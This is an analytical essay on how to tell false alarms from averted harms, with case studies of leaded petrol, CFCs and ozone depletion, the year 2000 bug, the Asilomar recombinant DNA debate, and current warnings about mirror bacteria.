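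Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. American children averaged 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1978 and 3.6 by the late 1990s. The phase-out of leaded petrol may not explain the whole fall, because there were other sources of lead and the country had banned leaded paint indoors in 1971. But *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review for the World Health Organization, found that blood lead had closely followed the use of lead in petrol.

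Researchers have since found effects on children's intelligence at around 5 micrograms per decilitre, a third of the average American child's level in 1978. Most of the damage is permanent. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a recent systematic review, attributes millions of premature deaths to leaded petrol, partly through heart disease and strokes. The evidence of widespread harm is much firmer than any count of the deaths. Such counts are very uncertain because heart disease has many causes, people also absorbed lead from paint, pipes and food, and few had their blood tested before the 1970s, so researchers have to estimate how much lead earlier generations absorbed.

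### Whether the case was as clear in 1925

It was reasonable for the committee to say that it had found no immediate danger, and hindsight can make us unfair to the people who let sales resume. Nobody at the conference had shown that exhaust from leaded petrol had made a member of the public ill. Laboratories could not routinely measure very small amounts of lead until around 1970. Henderson's estimate of how much lead people would inhale was too high. Many experts also feared that the country would run out of oil, which made more efficient engines seem urgent.

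But the Surgeon General had already written to the manufacturers in 1922 that lead poisoning is cumulative and often results from tiny daily doses, and doctors had more than a century of experience with workers who breathed lead dust. Both sides argued from precedent, but Hayhurst relied on two years of leaded petrol, while his opponents relied on the long record of lead itself. The longer record was better evidence because it included harms that took years to appear.

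There were also alternatives to lead. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol, and praised the blend for preventing knock. By April 1925 he said that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Alcohol cost more, so waiting for better evidence would have made fuel more expensive, but drivers would still have had usable fuel.

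Several inexpensive studies could have reduced the uncertainty. Chemists could already measure lead in dust, and the Bureau of Mines had found that the dust in its exhaust chamber was 10 per cent lead. Yearly samples from streets and garages would have shown whether lead was building up. New York City's ban lasted more than three years, so researchers could have compared dust there with dust from cities where leaded petrol was on sale. They could also have re-examined the committee's 252 subjects every few years, alongside people from towns where the fuel was not sold.

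None of this would have revealed the effect on children's intelligence. Psychologists already had intelligence tests, and a study comparing two groups of about 140 children each would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. It would have been harder to separate the effects of leaded petrol, lead paint and poverty. Researchers would also have had to wait for children to grow up with the fuel. They might have had an answer by the 1940s, when another doctor reported lasting behavioural problems in children who had seemingly recovered from lead poisoning.

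## The ozone layer and the year 2000 bug: disasters that did not come

Thomas Midgley, whose team at General Motors discovered that lead stopped engine knock, led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators a few years later. CFCs also turned out to be dangerous, because they damage the ozone layer, but governments restricted them before most of the harm occurred. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that could not handle dates after 1999, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The ozone warning was correct, and the year 2000 warnings were right about some failures and badly wrong about others, though some people now cite both episodes as scares that came to nothing.

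### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs made refrigerators safer. Earlier refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked, while CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured one CFC in the air over the Atlantic and found that most of what people had released was still there. He wrote in 1973 that the gas posed "no conceivable hazard".

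Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would eventually go. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom (Cl), which reacts with ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from the ozone, passes it to a free oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The main CFCs last roughly 50 to 100 years, so ozone loss would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

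### From the prediction to the treaty

Molina and Rowland published their prediction in June 1974. Manufacturers replied, correctly, that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. They also argued that volcanoes and sea salt released far more chlorine than CFCs did, but this objection was weak because rain removes most natural chlorine before it reaches the stratosphere.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making any that reputable evidence showed to endanger health. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier. But Kehoe and his colleagues did most of the research on lead, while scientists with no ties to DuPont kept studying the ozone layer.

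The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued emissions to eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. Someone who reviewed the warning in 1984 could reasonably have called it exaggerated.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their Halley station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this, because the forecasts left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the Antarctic stratosphere in winter. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the ozone treaties, explains that a ring of strong winds traps very cold air over the continent, where normally harmless chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles.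 When sunlight returns in spring, it releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause but did not foresee where the damage would be worst.

Some scientists still suspected that unusual weather explained the hole. In September 1987 a research aircraft flew into the hole, and its instruments measured low ozone where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) was high. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, before scientists had published these results.

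The original treaty only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, so chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer countries had more time and received money to help them switch. The treaty later phased out HCFCs, the first substitutes, which also damage ozone. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes the most recent extension, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits the next substitutes, HFCs, because they warm the climate.

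### A world without controls

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a future in which governments never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 per cent a year. Their model linked the chemistry of the atmosphere to its temperature and winds.

| Year | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The world has lost 17 per cent of its ozone, compared with 1980 |
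| 2053–58 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing |
| 2060 | Ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers |
| 2065 | The world has lost 67 per cent of its ozone |

The collapse over the tropics happens because ozone loss changes how air circulates. More air rises there, which cools the lower stratosphere until it is cold enough for reactions like those in the Antarctic.

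The exact figures depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 3 per cent a year, production would increase tenfold between the signing of the treaty and 2065. *It's official*, a post on a geology blog, points out that the model also leaves out the chemical effects of more ultraviolet light in the lower atmosphere and the effect on sea temperatures of the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases.

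People are also unlikely to have done nothing for eighty years while skin cancer became much more common. The simulation compares the treaty with never acting, which is the right comparison for deciding whether the warning was a false alarm, but it overstates the treaty's benefit compared with waiting until, say, 2005. Waiting would still have done considerable harm because CFCs last so long.

### The recovery so far

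Ozone-destroying chemicals over the Antarctic peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The last full international assessment, published in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their policies in place. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

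The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of this recovery, because it also depends on the weather. In 2025 the Antarctic hole was one of the smallest in decades. WMO (2026) reports that the missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles (25 million square kilometres) at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, attributes this to an unusually strong ring of winds. Paul Newman, who led the simulation, estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. Someone who looked only at the hole's size could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved in 2025 or that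 the treaty had failed in 2026.

### Two-digit dates

The year 2000 bug had a much simpler cause. Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers stored years as two digits. A program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would calculate 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. It might then reject the record, crash, or ignore the minus sign and treat the person as 65 years old. Other programs would sort 2000 before 1999 or fail to recognise 2000 as a leap year.

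Programmers could expand every year to four digits, or have the program read 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029. Either repair was easy for a single date, but it was hard to find every date in millions of lines of old code, often without the people who had written it, and then to test that the repaired systems still worked together.

Predictions of the damage from the year 2000 bug varied widely. Many programmers expected wrong bills, late wages and failed orders. Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, put the chance of a severe global recession at 70 per cent. Some writers expected power grids and banks to collapse and advised people to store food.

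The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug. The consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals are rough, partly because many firms replaced computers they would soon have replaced anyway.

Some faults still occurred. On 28 December 1999 thousands of British card terminals stopped working because they checked dates four days ahead, and shops had to use paper slips. An American military ground station could not process spy satellite images for several hours, apparently because of a faulty repair. The most serious known case was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May 2000. But no country suffered a long power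 cut or a banking collapse, and the bug caused no recession.

### The countries that spent little

Critics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin argue that most of the spending on the year 2000 bug was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States, Britain or Australia, but had few serious failures. About 1.5 million American small businesses had reportedly made no repairs. On the first working day of 2000, the government agency that supports small firms received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly as many as on a normal day. Many American schools were also unprepared but had little trouble.

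This is the best evidence against the warnings, because it compares people who acted with people who did not. Defenders of the repairs have several replies, some stronger than others.

The most persuasive explanation is that Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers corrected their products for every customer, so a shop in Naples could receive a repaired accounting program without spending anything on the year 2000 bug. The critics' comparison therefore shows how much difference a firm's own extra effort made when its suppliers had already done much of the work, not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

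Countries that began preparing late also benefited from earlier work elsewhere. By 1999 engineers had better tools and knew which equipment needed attention. They had found, for example, that few of the chips inside lifts, pumps and power stations used the year in a way that mattered. Late starters could skip many checks, so a small budget did not always mean little useful work.

Russia had few problems partly because it depended less on computers, and staff could still run many systems by hand. This explains much less about Italy and South Korea, which were richer and had computerised banks and factories. Shared repairs cannot fully explain these countries either, because large banks and government departments often ran programs written only for them. Unless these organisations quietly did much more work than critics assume, many of the remaining faults must have been minor or easy to fix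 when they appeared.

The critics are therefore probably right that some countries spent too much, especially on checking low-risk equipment. But the first repairs to a bank's payment system could be worth far more than the last checks on its lifts, so unnecessary spending late in the programme does not mean that the whole programme was wasteful.

A rough calculation shows how likely a disaster had to be to justify the total spending. The American bill of $100 billion was about 1 per cent of a year's output, and the recession of 1973–75 cut output by about 3 per cent. If a similar recession would have cost 3 per cent of a year's output, the repairs had to reduce its probability by about 33 percentage points to pay for themselves. Anyone who believed Yardeni's estimate of 70 per cent had good reason to spend the money, but someone who put the chance at 5 per cent would have had to justify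 most of the bill by the smaller failures the repairs prevented and the better computers the money bought.

### How to tell an averted harm from a false alarm

A false alarm and an averted harm both end without a disaster, so investigators need other evidence to tell them apart. They can compare places that acted with places that did not, look for early or partial harm, and model what would have happened without action.

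Comparing places that acted with places that did not works best when action in one place does not protect another. The comparison is clear for swine flu in 1976, because the virus also failed to spread in countries that had not vaccinated anyone. It is less clear for the year 2000 bug, because repairs made in one place also protected others. It cannot settle the ozone case, because CFCs from every country mix in the same atmosphere.

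Early harm is useful evidence because it shows that the predicted cause operates in practice. The Antarctic hole showed this for ozone, especially once aircraft had found the chlorine. The year 2000 bug caused failures years before the deadline. A Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. Date faults could also damage machinery. At the end of 1996, computers at an aluminium smelter in New Zealand shut down because their software did not allow for the 366th day of a leap year, and the same happened two hours later at a smelter in Tasmania.

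These incidents prove that date faults were real, but not that thousands of them together would have caused a recession. A later fault in Germany was a serious nuisance but not a catastrophe. On 1 January 2010, a date fault in the chips of about 30 million German bank cards stopped many people from paying or withdrawing cash. Banks got most of the cards working again within days by changing the settings on their machines. But this was a single fault in a rich country. In 2000, many more systems could have failed at once, while the same programmers were needed everywhere.

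A model of what would have happened without action is most valuable when its parts have been tested independently. Chemists had measured the reactions that destroy ozone in laboratory experiments, and instruments on aircraft, balloons and satellites had recorded their effects. For the year 2000 bug, engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and see what failed. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant, the security system reportedly stopped letting people in or out. Such tests were convincing for individual machines, but nobody had a reliable way to add up the results for a whole economy, so Yardeni's estimate of 70 per cent was largely judgement.

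| Predicted harm | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs would destroy a dangerous amount of ozone | Averted harm, though the Antarctic hole still formed | Very high |
| Two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065 | Averted harm if production had kept growing | Moderate |
| Unrepaired business software would cause widespread, costly errors | Averted harm | High |
| The year 2000 bug would cause a severe recession | Probably a false alarm | Low |
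| The year 2000 bug would make civilisation collapse | False alarm | High |

Nobody can say with much confidence whether the year 2000 bug would have caused a recession without repairs, because every large economy repaired at least some of its important systems.

### When "we adapted" is a reason for calm

Counting averted harms as false alarms makes warnings look least reliable when people respond to them best. If people prevented every disaster that experts correctly predicted, someone who counted only the disasters that happened would conclude that the experts were always wrong, and might ignore their next correct warning.

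A more careful argument from precedent is that the danger was real but society dealt with it. This is a reason to expect a good outcome next time only if people will again notice the danger, have a remedy and use it. These conditions were unusually easy to meet for the year 2000 bug. Everyone knew the deadline, the remedy already existed, and a firm that ignored the problem risked its own business. CFCs were a harder problem because the damage fell on everyone, including people who had never used them, so no company or country could solve it alone. But fairly few companies made CFCs, and DuPont and others could profit from selling substitutes. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists behind the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

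The ozone layer still depends on monitoring and enforcement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Without the measurements, production could have continued unnoticed.

A larger gap remains in the treaty itself, which exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research published in April that found use had risen by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, with about 3.6 per cent escaping. At current rates, these emissions could delay the recovery of ozone outside the polar regions by about seven years.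 Governments postponed a decision on these chemicals in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In Kigali a year later, they agreed on $695 million to help poorer countries comply over the next three years, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on plans for more monitoring stations.

Programmers face another deadline on 19 January 2038. Many older systems store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a space that can hold no number above 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that limit on that date, and the clocks of unrepaired systems may then jump back to 1901. Newer systems use a larger space, but somebody still has to find and replace the old ones.

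## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a gene from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of the scientists best able to use it feared that it could create new diseases, and they persuaded colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. No such disease appeared. Laboratories later dropped most of their precautions, so people could see what happened without them, which nobody could do for the ozone layer.

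In 2024 another group of biologists warned against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things. The good safety record of recombinant DNA is an obvious reason to doubt the new warning. The strength of that reason depends on why the harms feared from recombinant DNA did not occur.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

The alarm began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In 1971 his laboratory was preparing to join the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to that of a virus that infects bacteria, and then put the hybrid into the bacterium *E. coli*. A graduate student, Janet Mertz, described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned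 Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. SV40 could also make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and nobody knew what bacteria carrying its genes would do inside a person. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

Some evidence about SV40 already existed, because manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some batches had contained the virus. Several million people had accidentally received it. In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed such evidence at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and found no sign that the vaccine had changed cancer rates. This was only moderately reassuring, because cancers can take decades to appear. Scientists could also infer little from it about a gut bacterium that would go on copying the viral DNA.

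By June 1973, recombining DNA was becoming much easier. Herbert Boyer told a conference that month that he and Stanley Cohen had joined DNA carrying two different antibiotic resistance genes and put it into *E. coli*. Two researchers in the audience asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study them.

The Academy put Berg in charge. His committee, which included James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, published its advice in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that it had few data and was judging a potential rather than a demonstrated risk.

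### Asilomar and the dispute in Cambridge

In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar to decide what should replace the pause. Berg chose the participants, nearly all of them experts in the research they were there to judge. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* recommended resuming most of the work behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. It advised scientists to be strictest at the beginning and change the rules as they learned more. It also recommended that a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, should wait.

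The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice (P1) to sealed rooms with airlocks and filtered air (P4). They also required biological containment, meaning host bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. The usual host was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that researchers had taken from a patient in the 1920s and grown in laboratories since. For riskier experiments, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues bred a weaker version that needed a nutrient the human gut does not supply.

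NIH wanted no more than one in 100 million of these weakened bacteria to be able to preserve the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. A tenth of a millilitre of dense culture can hold about 100 million bacteria, so someone who swallowed that much might take in one survivor. Weakening the bacteria therefore did not make escape impossible. Part of the protection came from what the survivor would meet next, including the bacteria already in the gut and the person's immune system.

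The guidelines alarmed the public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, although scientists had expected them to have a calming effect. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings on it the same month NIH issued the guidelines. Some of the strongest opponents were Harvard biologists, including the Nobel prizewinner George Wald. The city council asked for a pause on work at the two highest containment levels and appointed a panel of residents, among them a nurse and an engineer, to examine the question.

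After several months of hearings, the panel recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some additional safeguards, including a city oversight committee. The council agreed the next month. The panel was a modest check on Asilomar because its members, unlike Berg's guests, did not need the research for their careers. But they could judge only whether the precautions were reasonable given what biologists knew, and biologists still knew little about the hazards. Congress considered extending the rules to private companies but never did, although many firms followed them voluntarily.

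### Why NIH relaxed its rules

Three kinds of evidence made the danger look smaller. The first concerned the host bacterium, E. coli K-12. When British researchers had volunteers swallow K-12, it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that added DNA would not accidentally turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. To cause one, a bacterium has to survive the stomach, attach itself to the gut, resist the immune system and spread to other people. K-12 had lost several of these abilities, and one inserted gene was very unlikely to restore them all.

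The second was the discovery in 1977 that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that a cell has to edit out of its working copy of the gene before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so most genes taken directly from an animal would not work in them.

The third was a direct test. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH used polyoma, a virus that infects mice but does not make people ill. They chose it because a tiny quantity can infect a mouse, so the test would be very sensitive. Working in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, they put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then checked the animals' blood for antibodies to polyoma, a sign of infection. Other mice received the virus or its purified DNA for comparison.

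The results appeared in *Science* in 1979. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice by either route. When the researchers cut the viral DNA free and injected it, mice did become infected, so the DNA still worked and the test could detect an infection. Less reassuringly, some injected preparations in which two copies of the viral DNA were linked end to end also infected mice, though far less efficiently than the virus itself.

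Critics replied that this was a new route of infection, and that the researchers had tested only one virus in one weakened host. Both points were correct, but the comparison with the virus itself matters more. Scientists already handled polyoma routinely, and putting its DNA into bacteria made it much less infectious, the opposite of what people had feared. The experiment was also designed to reveal the danger if it existed, whereas the early studies of leaded petrol had little chance of finding harm to children.

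The safety record added only limited evidence at this stage. By 1978 researchers had published more than 250 investigations using recombinant DNA, apparently without an accident. But if each had carried a 1.2 per cent chance of causing one, all 250 would still have passed safely about 5 per cent of the time (0.988²⁵⁰), so the record alone could not rule out a risk of that size. An accident that led to cancer might also have gone unnoticed for years. The case for relaxing the rules therefore rested mostly on knowing why K-12 was harmless and on having tested it.

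NIH made the first major revision to its guidelines in December 1978, before the polyoma articles came out, and then revised them about every three months. Because the guidelines were graded, NIH could move one class of experiment at a time to a lower containment level. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with K-12.

### Whether it was a false alarm

Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. By 1979 he was publicly urging the government to stop regulating the research, and he thought the signatories had raised an alarm with no evidence of danger. Berg continued to defend what they had done. In 1995 he and Maxine Singer, another of the Asilomar organisers, wrote that scientists had since carried out millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg also later argued that the public had trusted scientists because they had raised the issue themselves.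 Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the dispute, had a less positive view, recalling about five years of recriminations between scientists and the public.

The two men agreed about the biology but disagreed about whether ignorance was a good enough reason to stop. The later record is strong evidence about the biology. If precautions had been preventing an epidemic, accidents should have become more common after NIH relaxed the precautions and thousands of laboratories took up the technique, but they didn't. The warning that ordinary experiments with K-12 might start an epidemic was therefore almost certainly a false alarm.

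That verdict does not cover every experiment the committee worried about. Regulators still restrict work with toxins and dangerous germs, so there is no record of what would happen without precautions. Moving genes between organisms can also make a disease worse. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had added a mouse gene to a mousepox virus and that the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice.

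The historian Susan Wright argued more broadly in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists who wanted to get on with their research had narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and had paid less attention to laboratory workers and deliberate misuse. This is a fair criticism of the meetings. It does not weaken the evidence on epidemics, but that evidence does not settle the risks to laboratory workers or the risk of misuse.

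Berg's argument about the pause is stronger than Watson's. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and scientists used the following years to find out whether the danger was real. The stricter rules of 1976 were a greater burden on research, and Watson's complaint is more persuasive about how long they took to relax. But even under those rules, researchers could continue at a higher level of containment, and human insulin made in bacteria was on sale by 1982.

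In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life", a problem that better experiments could not solve. This turned out not to matter for E. coli K-12, because it died out by itself, but mirror bacteria might persist.

### Why mirror bacteria might be different

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, so it could come only from a laboratory, and nobody has made one.

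In December 2024, 38 scientists, including experts in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), starts from the fact that living things recognise and attack one another largely by molecular shape. Immune cells have to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces before the body can mount its full response. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably cause animals to make antibodies.

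Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the person. The same might happen in many animals and plants. Much of the Falmouth meeting's reassurance about K-12 would then not apply, because a bacterium needs special abilities to cause disease mainly when the body's defences work against it. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror bacteria might infect a wide range of species without being adapted to any of them.

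Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators keep ordinary bacteria in check. The viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the predators might be unable to digest one, so it could spread like an invasive species with few enemies. However, much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The article argues that some nutrients have no handedness, and that the bacterium's escape from predators might make up for the food it could not use. The authors could not rule out a catastrophe, though they do not claim that one is certain.

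Some of the authors had wanted to create such cells. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review feature, describes a February 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund. That year the Foundation awarded two grants for work towards mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The grants went to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale, and researchers from both universities later signed the warning.

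Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had worked towards creating mirror cells. In *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she told Scientific American that she now fears irreversible ecological damage and loss of life. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse name the biochemist Michael Kay as another researcher who changed his mind. Most of the authors had been sceptical at first. They gave up the goal after studying how immune systems and ecosystems might respond, and because they saw few benefits that chemists could not get in other ways.

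People who abandon their own research have little obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers, which is a point in favour of the warning about mirror bacteria. But Berg and his colleagues also acted against their own interests in 1974, and their main fear proved unfounded, so a warning of this kind can be sincere and still be wrong.

### What the sceptics dispute

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would be much of a threat, because he expects them to compete poorly with natural ones. Natural bacteria have evolved over billions of years to find food where they live. A mirror cell would be poorly equipped to use much of the available food, and scientists would probably have built it to survive in a laboratory dish.

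In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington on such questions. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the published proceedings, records wide disagreement. Participants did not know whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, how quickly an immune system would respond to them or which predators could eat them. One participant said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another said it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

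Some participants also raised a selection effect. Biologists' knowledge of invasive bacteria comes from organisms that survived, while the many that failed left little trace. If a new kind of organism usually dies out, evidence from the survivors will make mirror bacteria look more dangerous than they are.

These objections make a catastrophe less likely, but none of them shows that the probability is negligible. Ellington's argument concerns the average mirror bacterium in the average place. The warning could still be right if just one strain can live somewhere, because bacteria evolve quickly once they have a foothold. A warm, well-fed animal whose immune system did not respond to the bacteria might be an easier place to live than soil or seawater. Nobody has measured whether the advantages would outweigh the disadvantages, so a confident estimate in either direction would be hard to defend.

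### What scientists and official bodies have advised

The 2024 article recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. Its authors promised a year of discussions. In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar, fifty years after the original conference, and later met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that hundreds of scientists, ethicists and security experts supported the call for safeguards. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and backed its main findings.

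WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) accepts that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, advises countries to agree on safeguards well before anyone can create such an organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group was known to be trying to create one by July 2026, and that experts thought success would take another 10 to 30 years.

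This agreement among institutions is less independent than it appears. David Relman, who co-wrote the Carnegie commentary with Cuéllar and Hinderstein, also signed the 2024 article. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of a charity that several of the article's authors advise. WHO largely restates the 2024 analysis. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a July 2026 RAND Corporation study by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, starts from the scientists' assessment and does not test it. The German review is therefore stronger evidence than several more endorsements would be, though it too had to rely on inference.

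None of this advice is binding. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), also published by RAND, still described the policy discussions as emerging. Most of the remaining dispute concerns research that is not meant to make mirror bacteria easier to build but might do so. Scientists have not agreed on which of this research to restrict, and too broad a rule would hold back useful medicines. At a Geneva meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow prohibitions instead of a sweeping framework.

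### Testing, recall and existing defences

Researchers could run the polyoma experiment because its worst outcome was minor. If the mice had fallen ill, the researchers would have destroyed them and NIH would have kept its rules. Testing living mirror bacteria would require creating them first, and Kalra, Crawford and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible as soon as someone succeeds.

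A sealed laboratory might hold mirror bacteria as safely for one experiment as Fort Detrick held polyoma, but laboratories have accidents, and the bacteria would have to stay contained for as long as anyone kept them. Weakening them, as Curtiss weakened K-12, would help less than it did then, because a rare survivor might face no effective defences outside the laboratory. Others could also copy the method and leave out the safeguards. Even a reassuring result would cover only one strain in a few kinds of animal, and would not show how that strain might evolve in the sea.

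Researchers can safely test parts of the argument, however. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested exposing animals or laboratory-grown tissue to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a worldwide catastrophe requires mirror bacteria both to evade immune systems and to thrive in the wild, and that someone gives each an independent 30 per cent chance. The chance of both is then 9 per cent. If experiments showed a strong immune response and that person lowered the first estimate to 5 per cent, the chance of both would fall to 1.5 per cent. Tests of harmless components could therefore greatly lower the estimated risk, or raise it if the immune response proved weak.

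The second difference is whether the bacteria could be recalled after a release. Nobody needed to recall K-12, because it could not persist. If Ellington is right, the same would be true of mirror bacteria, but nobody can safely test how well they would survive in the wild. If they did persist, there would be no way to collect them again. WHO expects only a few existing antibiotics to work against them. Scientists might develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but probably could not protect every vulnerable species.

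The evidence about existing defences is also much weaker for mirror bacteria. People had always lived with *E. coli*, and laboratory workers had handled K-12 for decades, often carelessly. Fredrickson recalls that biologists used to draw up cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug in the tube to protect them. No such experience shows that defences would work against mirror bacteria, and the evidence that they would fail comes from experiments on isolated molecules. Some defences, such as stomach acid, do not depend on handedness, but some ordinary bacteria get past them.

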